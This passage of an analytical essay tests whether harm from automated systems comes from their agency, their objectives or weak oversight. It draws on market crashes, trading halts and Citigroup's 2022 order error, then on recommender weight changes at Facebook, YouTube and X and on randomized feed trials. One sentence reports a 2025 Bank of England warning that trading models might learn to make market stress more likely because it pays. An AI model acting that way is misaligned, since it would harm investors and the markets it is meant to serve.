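Noss and colleagues at the Bank of England then estimated how far the visible imbalance of orders should have moved the price. Their model predicts a fall of between 1.03 and 2.87 percent. The pound fell 1.8 percent in the first 15 seconds, within that range, but the rest of the fall was far too large to have been caused by the selling alone.

A safeguard may have driven buyers away. The exchange for sterling futures automatically paused trading during the fall. Some firms are thought to use the futures price as a guide when they quote prices for the currency itself, so the pause may have left them without one. Another possible explanation is that the staff on duty at some banks at that hour had lower risk limits and less appetite for risk. Noss and colleagues say it is hard to know how much weight to give these explanations.

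*New data sheds light on sterling flash crash* (2018), from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), shows how completely the dealers withdrew. It covers about 30,000 transactions in currency derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the exchange rate. Dealers, including investment banks, normally traded about £32 million of these a second, but during the crash they traded £0.2 million a second. The gap between buying and selling prices grew to 60 times its usual size. Hedge funds, asset managers and high-frequency traders raised their share of trading from 35 to 98 percent, but the total traded was too small to stop the fall. The FCA estimates that trouble in derivatives fed back into the main currency market and made trading conditions there 12 percent worse.

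These figures do not fit the simple account that automated traders leave the market while people stay. They also do not show that automated traders were harmless, because the FCA groups high-frequency firms with pension managers and hedge funds. The pound's fall had no lasting consequences for financial stability, according to Noss and colleagues.

In both cases, a control stopped one market while a closely linked market kept trading, so traders in the second market lost either their guide to the right price or their means of hedging. This resembles the breakdown of arbitrage in 2010. It suggests that the oversight explanation needs refining, because a halt can protect the market it covers while damaging a linked one.

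### The market-wide halts of March 2020

The market-wide rule avoids that problem by halting trading in shares and options together. Falling share prices triggered it on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. Oil prices also collapsed on 9 March. Each fall reached the 7 percent threshold but not the next one.

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
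| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The MWCB Working Group concludes that the halts worked as intended and appear to have calmed the market without causing harm. All of the more than 9,000 listed securities stopped trading in time, and every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Prices fluctuated less after the reopenings. The process was not fully automatic, because the Chicago exchange did not receive the electronic halt message. Its staff waited for an announcement on a conference call and stopped futures trading by hand about a minute later. Traders had bought and sold some 4,400 contracts by then.

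The report's conclusion that the halts calmed the market is weaker than its conclusion that they functioned as designed. Exchanges wrote the report, with advisers from large trading firms such as Citadel Securities and Virtu. Its main evidence for a calming effect is that volatility fell after the halts, but volatility often falls after an extreme moment. The index also went lower after every halt, and on three of the four days it closed below the level that had triggered the halt.

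*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses a better method, with a comparison group. It found that immediately after trading resumed, share prices became more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But the halts also increased trading, especially purchases of the shares that had fallen most, and the study concludes that on balance the halts helped to stabilise the market. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade group with an interest in the answer, reported similar results in 2022. According to Investment Executive, the group's researchers found that selling pressure eased after the halts but the gap between buying and selling prices widened.

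Halts could do harm before they begin if traders rush to sell while they still can, which economists call the magnet effect. In 2016 a subcommittee advising the SEC cited some evidence of it from China, where selling intensified as the market approached a 7 percent threshold, and wanted to move the US threshold back to 10 percent. The MWCB Working Group replies that the S&P 500 fell 6.07 percent on 11 March 2020 without reaching 7 percent, and that the index stopped falling at a different level after each halt, so the next threshold, 13 percent, did not seem to pull it down.

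This argument is reasonable for the 13 percent threshold but is a poor test of the 7 percent one. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, which left little time for a rush, and one near miss is weak evidence. To detect a magnet effect, researchers would need to measure whether selling sped up more as the market neared the threshold than it does in similar falls when no halt is near.

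A more basic limitation of the March halts as evidence in the dispute about agency is that they did not test whether a halt can break a loop between trading programs. Investors had good reasons to sell, and prices did not rebound within minutes as they had in 2010. The halts did show that exchanges can stop the whole market in an orderly way.

### Citigroup's missing limit

The clearest evidence on pre-trade limits comes from an error at Citigroup on 2 May 2022, because the two UK regulators traced the order through each limit. A trader in London who wanted to sell $58 million of European shares typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units, each worth about $7,700, instead of the field for the total value. This created an order for $444 billion.

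The screen hid the mistake. It normally showed the order's value, but a price feed was down and the software substituted a price of −1, so the total came to −58 million, close enough to the figure the trader expected. A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible without scrolling, and the trader could dismiss the soft ones without reading them. One warning, at the bottom of the list, concerned the order's total value, but with no price feed it showed only a message that the value could not be found.

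| Stage | Amount stopped | Amount left |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks when the trader entered the order | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| First checks in the trading system | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | $163 billion | About $26 billion |
| Trader cancels the order | Everything still unsold | None |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the cancellation. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4 percent within five minutes, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), and Citigroup lost $48 million. The two regulators later fined it a total of £61.6 million.

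Citigroup's existing controls stopped more than half of the order before any of it reached an exchange. A hard block on the total value of such orders would have stopped all of it, but only the New York desk had one, in place since 2013; the London desk did not. Another control suspended sales of a share once its price had moved by a set percentage. Staff had raised the threshold from 5 to 15 percent in March 2020 because of the pandemic and had not reviewed it since.

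People monitoring the system did little better. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the colleague covering for it did not pass on 284 alerts. Another team's software filtered out most of the alerts it received, and that team e-mailed about the problem 20 minutes after the order had ended. A kill function is of limited use until someone notices the mistake, and the trader found this one at 9:07, while checking a colleague's entry on a different screen. Cancelling the order then took several attempts and about three minutes.

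This is the best evidence for the oversight explanation among the later cases. A hard block on the total would have prevented the whole loss without changing the software's agency or objective. The trading program even limited the damage by spreading the sales over the day according to how much each share had traded at that hour in the past. Unlike the sell program in the Flash Crash, such a schedule does not speed up when other traders become busier.

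A lack of rules did not cause the accident, however. The PRA had repeatedly criticised Citigroup's trading controls since 2018. In May 2018, another mishandled order had cost the firm $2.7 million. Between January 2020 and February 2021, its traders changed one of their own limits on order size 985 times without the required approval. As at Knight, a regulator had demanded effective controls years earlier and the firm still did not have them. An assessor who treats the date of a new rule as the date oversight improved will therefore misjudge the effects of both the rule and the oversight.

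### Why a fall in crashes would prove little

Crashes are too rare for a count before and after the reforms to show whether the controls worked, though such counts are often used that way. The S&P 500 has fallen 7 percent or more below the previous close on only 16 days since 1962, and four of those were in March 2020. The other 12 came before the price bands took effect in April 2013, about one every four years. At that rate, there was roughly a one in five chance of seeing none between April 2013 and the pandemic even if the reforms had no effect. The real chance was higher, since such days tend to cluster.

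A count of famous crashes also misses the small ones. Barnes, in *FCA says HFT firms exacerbate and profit from flash crashes*, describes research on large and medium-sized UK companies between January 2014 and June 2015. The research found that brief crashes and jumps in single shares happened more often than the well-known events, and that high-frequency firms worsened and profited from them. These moves can do harm without coming near a market-wide threshold.

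The markets were also changing. In US government bonds, computerised firms gained access to the main dealer platforms only in the mid-2000s, and by 2014 they did most of the trading there. They usually hold small positions overnight, and many have less capital than banks. The U.S. Department of the Treasury and the other agencies asked whether the changes that improved conditions on ordinary days had also brought rare but severe disruptions. If so, a simple count of disruptions would understate what the controls achieved, because they were protecting a more fragile market. The count would overstate their effect if trading firms had become more careful on their own after 2010.

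Regulators also changed several things at once, so before-and-after figures can't show which measure mattered. Along with the bands and the new halts, they banned stub quotes, which removed the source of the one-cent trades regardless of how the programs behaved. A better study would compare similar securities with and without a given control on the same day.

None of the official accounts of these episodes attributes the disruption to a program that had learned its own strategy or planned far ahead. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee did warn in April 2025 that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. This hypothetical behavior would be a harm of agency in the full sense. The controls described here would limit the size of the resulting price moves but would not remove a model's reason to cause them.

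## Testing the objective explanation on platforms that changed their feeds

The controls that regulators added after 2010 didn't change the objectives of trading programs. Social media companies have done nearly the opposite, several times changing what their ranking software rewards while keeping the same kind of software, which still orders feeds without a person approving each choice. If badly chosen objectives cause much of the harm that critics attribute to recommenders, that harm should have changed when the objectives did. Even if it clearly did, that wouldn't prove agency harmless, because the harm may require both a bad objective and a system that pursues it effectively, as it did in the earlier numerical model.

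### How an engagement ranker scores a post

To turn its predictions into a single score for each post, an engagement ranker multiplies the chance of each reaction by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + …

Engineers choose the weights, so by changing one they change the system's objective without touching its ability to predict.

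Facebook keeps its weights secret and often says that publishing them would help people game the system. Some became public in 2021 through internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report the points the company assigned in 2018. A like was worth one point, and a significant comment was worth 30. An emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry", was worth five, as was sharing a post without adding text. Further multipliers depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

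Suppose a user could see either a friend's photo of a new dog or a page's post attacking a politician. The example below uses Facebook's weights with invented chances, and it leaves out the multipliers.

| Reaction | Weight | Dog photo | Political attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 30% × 1 = 0.30 | 8% × 1 = 0.08 |
| Angry reaction | 5 | 0% × 5 = 0 | 6% × 5 = 0.30 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 1% × 30 = 0.30 | 2% × 30 = 0.60 |
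| Score | | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Score with anger weighted at zero | | 0.60 | 0.68 |

The attack goes to the top, although the user is nearly four times as likely to like the photo. Setting the anger weight to zero narrows the gap, but the attack still ranks first because the formula gives an angry comment the same 30 points as a friendly one. If the chance of a comment on the attack were 1.5 percent instead of 2, its score would fall from 0.83 to 0.53 and the photo would move ahead. So the effect of the anger weight depends on how much people argue in the comments.

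The best-known account of these weights is Merrill and Oremus's (2021) *Washington Post* article, *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. The headline could be misread as saying that Facebook gave extra weight only to anger. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that all five new emoji reactions got the same extra weight, which the article itself mentions near the start. Anger was also rare. Facebook counted 429 million angry reactions a week in 2020, compared with 63 billion likes and 11 billion "love" reactions. At five points each, anger would have contributed about 2.1 billion points, against 63 billion from likes and 55 billion from "love". It could matter only because it was concentrated on certain posts. Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that it was "much more frequent" on political misinformation, toxic political posts and anti-vaccine content.

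### YouTube's change from clicks to watch time

YouTube made a large change to its objective well before Facebook did. Until 2012 its recommendations mainly rewarded clicks, which favoured videos with misleading titles and preview images. YouTube then began to reward watch time, the minutes people spent on a video. Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering there, later wrote that views immediately fell by 20 percent. The drop is good evidence that the objective strongly affects what people watch, but views don't measure harm. Watch time is also a proxy for how much viewers value a video, since a conspiracy film can hold someone's attention for an hour. YouTube later added surveys that ask viewers whether a video was worth their time.

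In January 2019 YouTube said it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, meaning those that come close to breaking its rules. Its examples included phony miracle cures and claims that the earth is flat. By December it had reported that Americans were spending 70 percent less time on such videos when the recommendation came from a channel they did not subscribe to. YouTube itself decided which videos were borderline, trained the software that identified them and measured the result. The figure shows that the change reduced exposure as YouTube intended, but not whether viewers came to believe fewer false things.

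A demotion like this lies somewhere between a change of objective and a form of oversight. Engineers leave the main goal in place and lower the score of items that a separate model, trained on people's judgements, has flagged. (YouTube has also used reinforcement learning, which could change how far ahead its recommender plans as well as what it rewards.)

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

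Facebook had changed its feed's objective several times before 2018. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the feed first favoured updates from friends. In the early 2010s it favoured posts that drew likes and clicks. This brought in a lot of clickbait, so Facebook began to promote professional news.

In January 2018, Facebook's head of News Feed announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) that the company would also prioritise posts that start conversations between people. Facebook called the new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said that research had found passive viewing to be worse for well-being than interacting with others, and predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook.

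The company also had a commercial reason. Metz, reporting for CNN Business, writes that internal charts from late 2017 showed comments, likes and reshares falling, and that staff quickly drew up a plan that December. According to Hagey and Horwitz, Facebook's teams never fully worked out why users had become less active, and feared that those users might eventually leave.

The change achieved that second aim. Tests in August 2018 found that it had slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day, while time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had said it would. The change also had some good effects on users. People found posts from close friends more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, and the posts from close friends were more trustworthy.

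But Facebook's surveys that summer found that many users thought their feeds had got worse. Company researchers concluded that the heavy weight on reshares was amplifying angry voices, and that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained in an e-mail to a Facebook official that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that white people are guilty of saying, which drew 16,000 comments, many of them arguing about race. Peretti also had a commercial reason to complain, because BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for readers and had lost 13 percent of its traffic in the first half of the year.

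Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had led it to increase its share of negative posts from half to 80 percent. Parties in Spain said they had learnt that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. This is the adversarial kind of proxy failure described earlier, in which people learn what a measure rewards and supply it. It could happen without the software planning or manipulating anyone, as long as the software rewarded comments consistently enough for publishers to notice.

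Facebook disputes how much its ranking is to blame for this. Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* reports that company spokesman Andy Stone said some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before platforms like Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook employed an integrity team to find and limit such abuse. Stone's point is a fair answer to the claim that the 2018 change created political hostility, but it doesn't address the narrower finding, by Facebook's own staff, that the change rewarded hostile posts.

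### The cut to the anger weight

Facebook then spent about three years reducing the weight it had given to emoji reactions. Merrill and Oremus reconstruct the sequence from the documents:

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Every emoji reaction counts as much as five likes |
| 2018 | Facebook cuts this to four |
| April 2019 | It starts demoting posts that attract a disproportionate share of angry reactions |
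| From July 2019 | Staff propose lower weights for "angry", "wow" and "haha", but Facebook drops the worldwide plan at the last minute |
| 2020 | It cuts all emoji reactions to one and a half likes |
| September 2020 | It cuts "angry" to zero and raises "love" and "sad" to two |

After the last change, company data scientists found that users were getting less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence. Users were as active as before.

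This is about the closest case in the public record to changing one factor at a time. Facebook's ranker had the same agency grades as the click-sorting feed described earlier, and the cut changed none of them. The ranker still predicted the same reactions with the same skill, but gave one of them no weight. If its agency had been enough to explain the harm, changing one number in its objective should have made no difference.

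However, Merrill and Oremus do not report how large the reductions were or how the data scientists measured them. Facebook also changed other signals in the same round, and some of the improvement may have come from those changes. For example, it stopped counting single-character comments, which people had used to push posts up the feed because each had been worth 15 likes.

Another of Facebook's fixes is harder to interpret. The 2018 ranker included "downstream MSI", which raised a post's score if the software predicted that people would comment on it or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing this component for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content. But Chan and colleagues count long-range predictions as a form of long-term planning. Removing downstream MSI therefore changed the objective and arguably made the ranker slightly less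 agentic, so the result could support either explanation. Still, forecasting how one post will spread is much less agentic than choosing today's posts to shape what a user will want next month.

### X's published ranking code

Outsiders know more about how X, formerly Twitter, ranks posts, because it has published some of its code. According to helloai's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*, the March 2023 release gave a weight of about +75 to a reply that the post's author then engaged with, and about −369 to a user reporting the post. With those weights, a 1-in-1,000 chance of a report roughly cancels out a 1-in-200 chance of such a reply. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* describes the heavy weight on negative feedback as a good feature, since people can improve their feeds by marking what they don't want. It also notes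 that platforms often adjust their weights, and that Twitter had already updated the file listing them once since releasing it.

In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing calls the release "highly redacted", although he saw no sign that the published parts were fake.

In January 2026 X released new code built around a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, which its engineers had adapted from the Grok-1 language model. Elon Musk promised a new release every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), and a revision followed on 15 May. According to Helloai, the 2023 system used hundreds of hand-designed features and many separate services, while the 2026 version is mostly one model.

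This makes X a poor test of the objective explanation. Replacing hand-designed features with a learned model increases underspecification, so X's ranker has gained agency since 2023. Its audience has also changed in that period, and its weights may have too. Any of these changes could explain a rise or fall in harmful posts over those three years. Published code also can't show what happened to users. It is useful mainly for grading a system and checking what its owner has chosen to reward.

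### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Most of the evidence above compares a platform before and after a change, but users, publishers and the news also change in the meantime. In Spain, for example, the digital risk firm Constella Intelligence found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about social and political debate rose by 43 percent in 15 months. Hagey and Horwitz mention this alongside the effects of the 2018 ranking. But the 15 months followed the clashes over Catalan independence in the autumn of 2017, so the count started before Facebook changed its feed, and during a crisis that would have made people angrier anyway.

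The September 2020 cut has a similar problem, because it came during a pandemic and shortly before a US presidential election. Timing could also bias the result in the other direction, since a simple before-and-after comparison would understate the benefit of the cut if the news was getting nastier that autumn.

Platforms can avoid much of this by giving some users the new ranking while others keep the old one, as Facebook often did in its internal tests. This controls for the news but not for changes in what publishers post, because users with the old ranking would also have seen some of the Polish party's extra attacks.

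Comparing countries could capture how publishers respond. Facebook had already reduced downstream MSI in a few places, including Ethiopia and Myanmar, before staff proposed doing so more widely. But it presumably chose those countries because it expected trouble there, which makes them hard to compare with others.

The documents are a selection, since a whistleblower chose what to copy and reporters chose what to quote. Gizmodo, which published many of them, calls them "an unfiltered, if fragmented, look" at how Facebook ranked posts. They are strong evidence that staff reached certain conclusions and warned their managers, but weaker evidence that every conclusion was right.

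### Who knew and who could stop it

Facebook's staff found the fault in their system early, unlike staff at Knight Capital, who could see that something was wrong but could not find the cause. One Facebook employee warned that favouring "controversial" posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In April 2019 a data scientist there proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach viewers who neither follow nor are friends with the original poster. That month, company researchers also reported what the Polish party had told them.

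The people who could act often chose not to, or waited. In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive content, proposed to Zuckerberg that Facebook extend the reduction in downstream MSI beyond political and health posts. According to her memo, he was open to testing the idea, but Facebook "wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook was judging changes to MSI by their effect on MSI, so it would reject a fix that made people comment less, even if the lost comments were mostly insults. In August 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that put less weight on whether people were likely to comment on or share political posts. Backstrom explained that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits.

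Facebook also simply failed to oversee its ranking system. It could halve a bad post's score, which would normally bury the post, since the average score was a few hundred. But in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion, so halving their scores still left them at the top of the feed. The weight on live video reached 600 times that of a like, and Facebook capped it at 60 times only after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021.

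The objective and poor oversight therefore both contributed to the harm, and better oversight would have helped mostly by correcting the objective sooner. Giving the software less agency would probably have helped less. Facebook could have stopped predicting users' reactions and ranked posts by the number of comments they had already received, as some newspapers do in their "most commented" lists. Publishers would still have had a reason to provoke people, though the software could no longer have shown each provocative post to the users most likely to react.

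These decisions fit Johnson and Verdicchio's objection that talk of machine agency hides human choices. Named people chose the weights, received warnings about them and decided when to change them.

### European cases over feed design

Regulators have begun to hold companies responsible for these choices. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In 2026 the European Commission, which enforces it, issued at least three preliminary findings about feed design. The first, in February, concerned TikTok. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports the Commission's view that features such as infinite scroll, which keeps loading new videos, can put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

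The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), published in July, covers infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the platforms' highly personalised recommenders. According to Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), which raises questions about the legality of such announcements, the Commission wants Meta to make its recommender "less engagement-oriented", which is a demand for a different objective.

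The third, from 6 November, is about ranking itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole" effect, in which the more someone interacts with one type of video, the more of it TikTok recommends, including videos about sadness, isolation or body image. A recommender that considers only the next video could produce this pattern, so the case would not show that TikTok's software plans ahead, even if the Commission is right.

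Preliminary findings are allegations. The company can examine the file and reply before the Commission decides whether it broke the law. The Commission can fine the company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover only after deciding that it did. The November finding was the fifth in the proceedings against TikTok. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) complains that none had yet had far-reaching consequences for the company.

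Several other DSA cases are not evidence about feeds. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 and accepted its proposed remedies the following July (Satellifacts, *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X*, 2026), but the breaches concerned verification badges, an advertising archive and researchers' access to data. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) discusses an investigation into sexualised images that users made with X's chatbot. The Commission's preliminary finding against Meta on 3 December 2026 concerns scam advertisements (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

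### American trials and settlements

US courts have gone further than the Commission, but in only a few cases. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. Scientific American reports that the jury faulted features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, as well as the companies' failure to warn users of the risks. A judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

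The second Los Angeles trial ended without a verdict. Two teenagers said the platforms' design caused their depression, anxiety and eating disorders. TikTok and YouTube settled with both teenagers before the trial, and Meta settled with one just before the trial and with the other during jury selection, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). Snap, which owns Snapchat, settled on 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial testing claims social media caused* (2026). Thousands of similar lawsuits are pending. The companies deny designing their platforms to addict young people.

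New Mexico won a separate case in March, when a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about safety. In August, a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and take measures to protect young users, according to exchange4media's *Meta agrees to $16.68 billion settlement over alleged social media harms*. The March verdict concerned what Meta told the public, as did a $25 billion penalty that a New Mexico judge imposed in October, after a jury found that Meta had misled Facebook users about privacy and its handling of hate speech. Meta says it will appeal.

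Meta agreed to the largest settlement on 26 August, eight days into a federal trial. It will pay nearly every US state and territory up to about $17 billion in total. A judge signed the settlement the same day, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). Around $5 billion of the money depends on rivals adopting similar measures (The Star, *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement*, 2026). The settlement contains no finding that the states were right, and Claims Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $16.7 Billion in Social Media Case* (2026) notes that Meta denied the allegations in the court filing.

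The Los Angeles verdict is the main court finding on harmful design, but it has limited bearing on ranking objectives because infinite scroll and autoplay would work the same way with a chronological feed. The jury also decided whether two companies had been negligent towards one person, which does not establish an average effect across millions of users. Research on that effect is mixed. Scientific American mentions studies that compare social media to gambling and others in which moderate users report higher well-being than non-users.

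The August settlement could eventually provide better evidence about objectives. Under its terms, users under 18 can choose a feed that isn't personalised (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). But they will also get a default limit of two hours a day, a block from midnight to 6 a.m. and no visible like counts, and those who choose the new feed will probably differ from those who don't. If their mental health improves, researchers will have trouble telling which change was responsible unless Meta introduces the changes at different times for different users.

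## Reading trials that compare algorithmic and chronological feeds

Researchers can avoid most of the problems of before-and-after comparisons by randomly assigning people to a ranked feed or to one that shows the newest posts first. An assessor can use such trials to find out whether a ranking system as a whole harms its users, but not which property of the system does the harm.

Switching to a chronological feed removes both an engagement ranker's objective and its goal-directedness, so a benefit could come from losing either. It can also remove posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, which some rankers add. If people in the chronological group became less hostile to their political opponents, the absence of those posts could also be the cause. Trials that keep the ranker but change its goal come closer to separating these causes.

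### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

The best-known trial ran on Facebook and Instagram from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to move some consenting users to chronological feeds while others kept the default ranking, and reported the results in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023). More than 20,000 people took part on each platform.

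The participants were heavy users. Those with the ranked feed spent 73 percent more time on the platform each day than the average US user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37 percent more, according to CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary from a research centre at New York University. Switching to the chronological feed therefore cut participants' time on the platform by about a fifth (1.37 ÷ 1.73 = 0.79).

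On the chronological feed, Facebook users saw fewer uncivil posts and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. But they also saw 15.2 percent more political content and 68.8 percent more content from untrustworthy sources. Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on disagreement over issues, political knowledge, other key attitudes or affective polarization, which is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. One possible reason is that the changes in content pushed attitudes in opposite directions and partly cancelled out.

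Two companion trials on Facebook each changed one part of the feed. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers cut the posts that 23,377 users saw from like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on eight attitudes. In the other trial, removing reshared posts lowered people's knowledge of the news but did not significantly affect polarization.

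A finding of "no significant effect" is compatible with a range of effect sizes, including zero. *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions*, a post on a statistics blog, reports an earlier prediction that every effect on survey answers would be 0.02 standard deviations or smaller, and an earlier warning that the trials would struggle to detect effects that small. For an opinion that splits a population evenly, 0.02 standard deviations is 1 percentage point.

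The same post gives one of the few statistically significant results. The chronological feed lowered news knowledge by 0.035 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval (the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well) from 0.008 to 0.061, which implies a standard error of about 0.0135. If the other outcomes were as precise, the trial had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.038, or about 2 percentage points on an evenly split question, but only about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of 0.02, or about 1 point. The trial is therefore good evidence against shifts of several points within three months, but weak evidence against a one-point shift, which could still decide a close election.

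### The emergency measures at Facebook

For part of this trial, Facebook's ranked feed differed from its usual one, because Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) criticize Guess and colleagues for not reporting these changes. Using a different dataset from Meta, they found that untrustworthy news fell by around 24 percent as a share of news views in a period that overlapped with the trial. They think the changes may explain a considerable part of the ranked feed's apparent advantage over the chronological one.

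Guess and colleagues had already acknowledged in their article that a different ranking system might have given different results, but readers could not have learned from that caveat that the comparison feed had changed partway through. The dispute has continued in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, which answers two of Guess's co-authors and argues that the omission raises fundamental questions about the reliability of the data.

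The ranked feed contained 40.9 percent less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, or 0.591 times as much. As a rough estimate, if the emergency measures cut the amount in the ranked feed by 24 percent throughout the trial, the usual ranking would have shown 0.591 ÷ 0.76 = 0.78 times as much as the chronological feed, or 22 percent less. The true figure could be higher or lower because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and most of the measures have no public start date. Bagchi and colleagues note that a surge of election misinformation may have hidden part of the measures' effect, in which case the usual ranking's advantage over the chronological feed would be smaller.

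The criticism weakens the findings about content more than those about attitudes. People in the chronological group saw far more untrustworthy content than the others, whatever the reason, and their attitudes still did not measurably change. But if Facebook's usual ranking is more divisive than the emergency version, the trial understated the usual ranking's harm.

Facebook's emergency measures apparently reduced misinformation by changing what its ranker promoted, while leaving it just as automatic. This supports the view that objectives and oversight matter, but the evidence is a before-and-after comparison made around an election, so other events at the time could also have affected the result.

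### Two experiments in one on X

In 2023, users of X could switch freely between a chronological tab called "Following" and a ranked tab called "For you", so Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues could run a trial without the company's help (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). They recruited active US users through the polling firm YouGov, assigned each person to one of the tabs at random, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. In the final survey, 85 percent said they had mostly or always done so.

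The 4,965 people who finished belong to two separate experiments. Each person was assigned either to keep their existing feed or to switch to the other one. Switching turned ranking off for the 3,759 who had been using the ranked feed and on for the 1,206 who had been using the chronological feed.

| Outcome | Effect of switching on | 95% interval | Effect of switching off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a person's policy priorities that Republicans tend to stress | +4.7 points | 0.7 to 8.7 | +0.9 |
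| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | 0.8 to 10.2 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 points | 1.8 to 13.0 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 points | 0.5 to 7.0 | +0.2 |
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 points | 0.7 to 9.7 | −1.6 |

None of the effects of switching off is statistically significant. Neither switch significantly changed affective polarization, party identification or well-being.

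The positive results come from the smaller experiment, and their intervals are wide. The 5.5-point effect on opinions about the Trump investigations corresponds to about 33 people in a group of 600. The interval runs from about 5 people to about 61, so the effect could be trivial or large. The figure for conservative accounts is based on only 556 people because many participants did not share their account names.

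A survey with many questions will also produce some differences by chance. Gauthier and colleagues therefore combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index, which gives firmer evidence than any single question. Switching the ranking on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21. That is about three times the smallest effect the Facebook and Instagram trial was likely to detect, so a lack of participants can't explain why that trial found no effect.

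The shift in users' views on immigration and Ukraine isn't necessarily harmful, and a conservative might think these users had become better informed. The result is troubling mainly if a company's ranking moves opinion in one direction without users knowing or choosing it. The trial doesn't support the more common complaint that feeds make people hate the other side.

### Why switching off did not undo switching on

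In the Facebook and Instagram trial, removing the ranking did not change political attitudes, which is often misread as showing that ranking has no effect on them. The results from X suggest instead that much of the ranking's influence remains after it is turned off, which Guess and colleagues' design could not have detected. While the ranking is on, it shows people posts from accounts they don't follow, and some people start following those accounts. Their chronological feeds then still carry those accounts' posts after the ranking is turned off.

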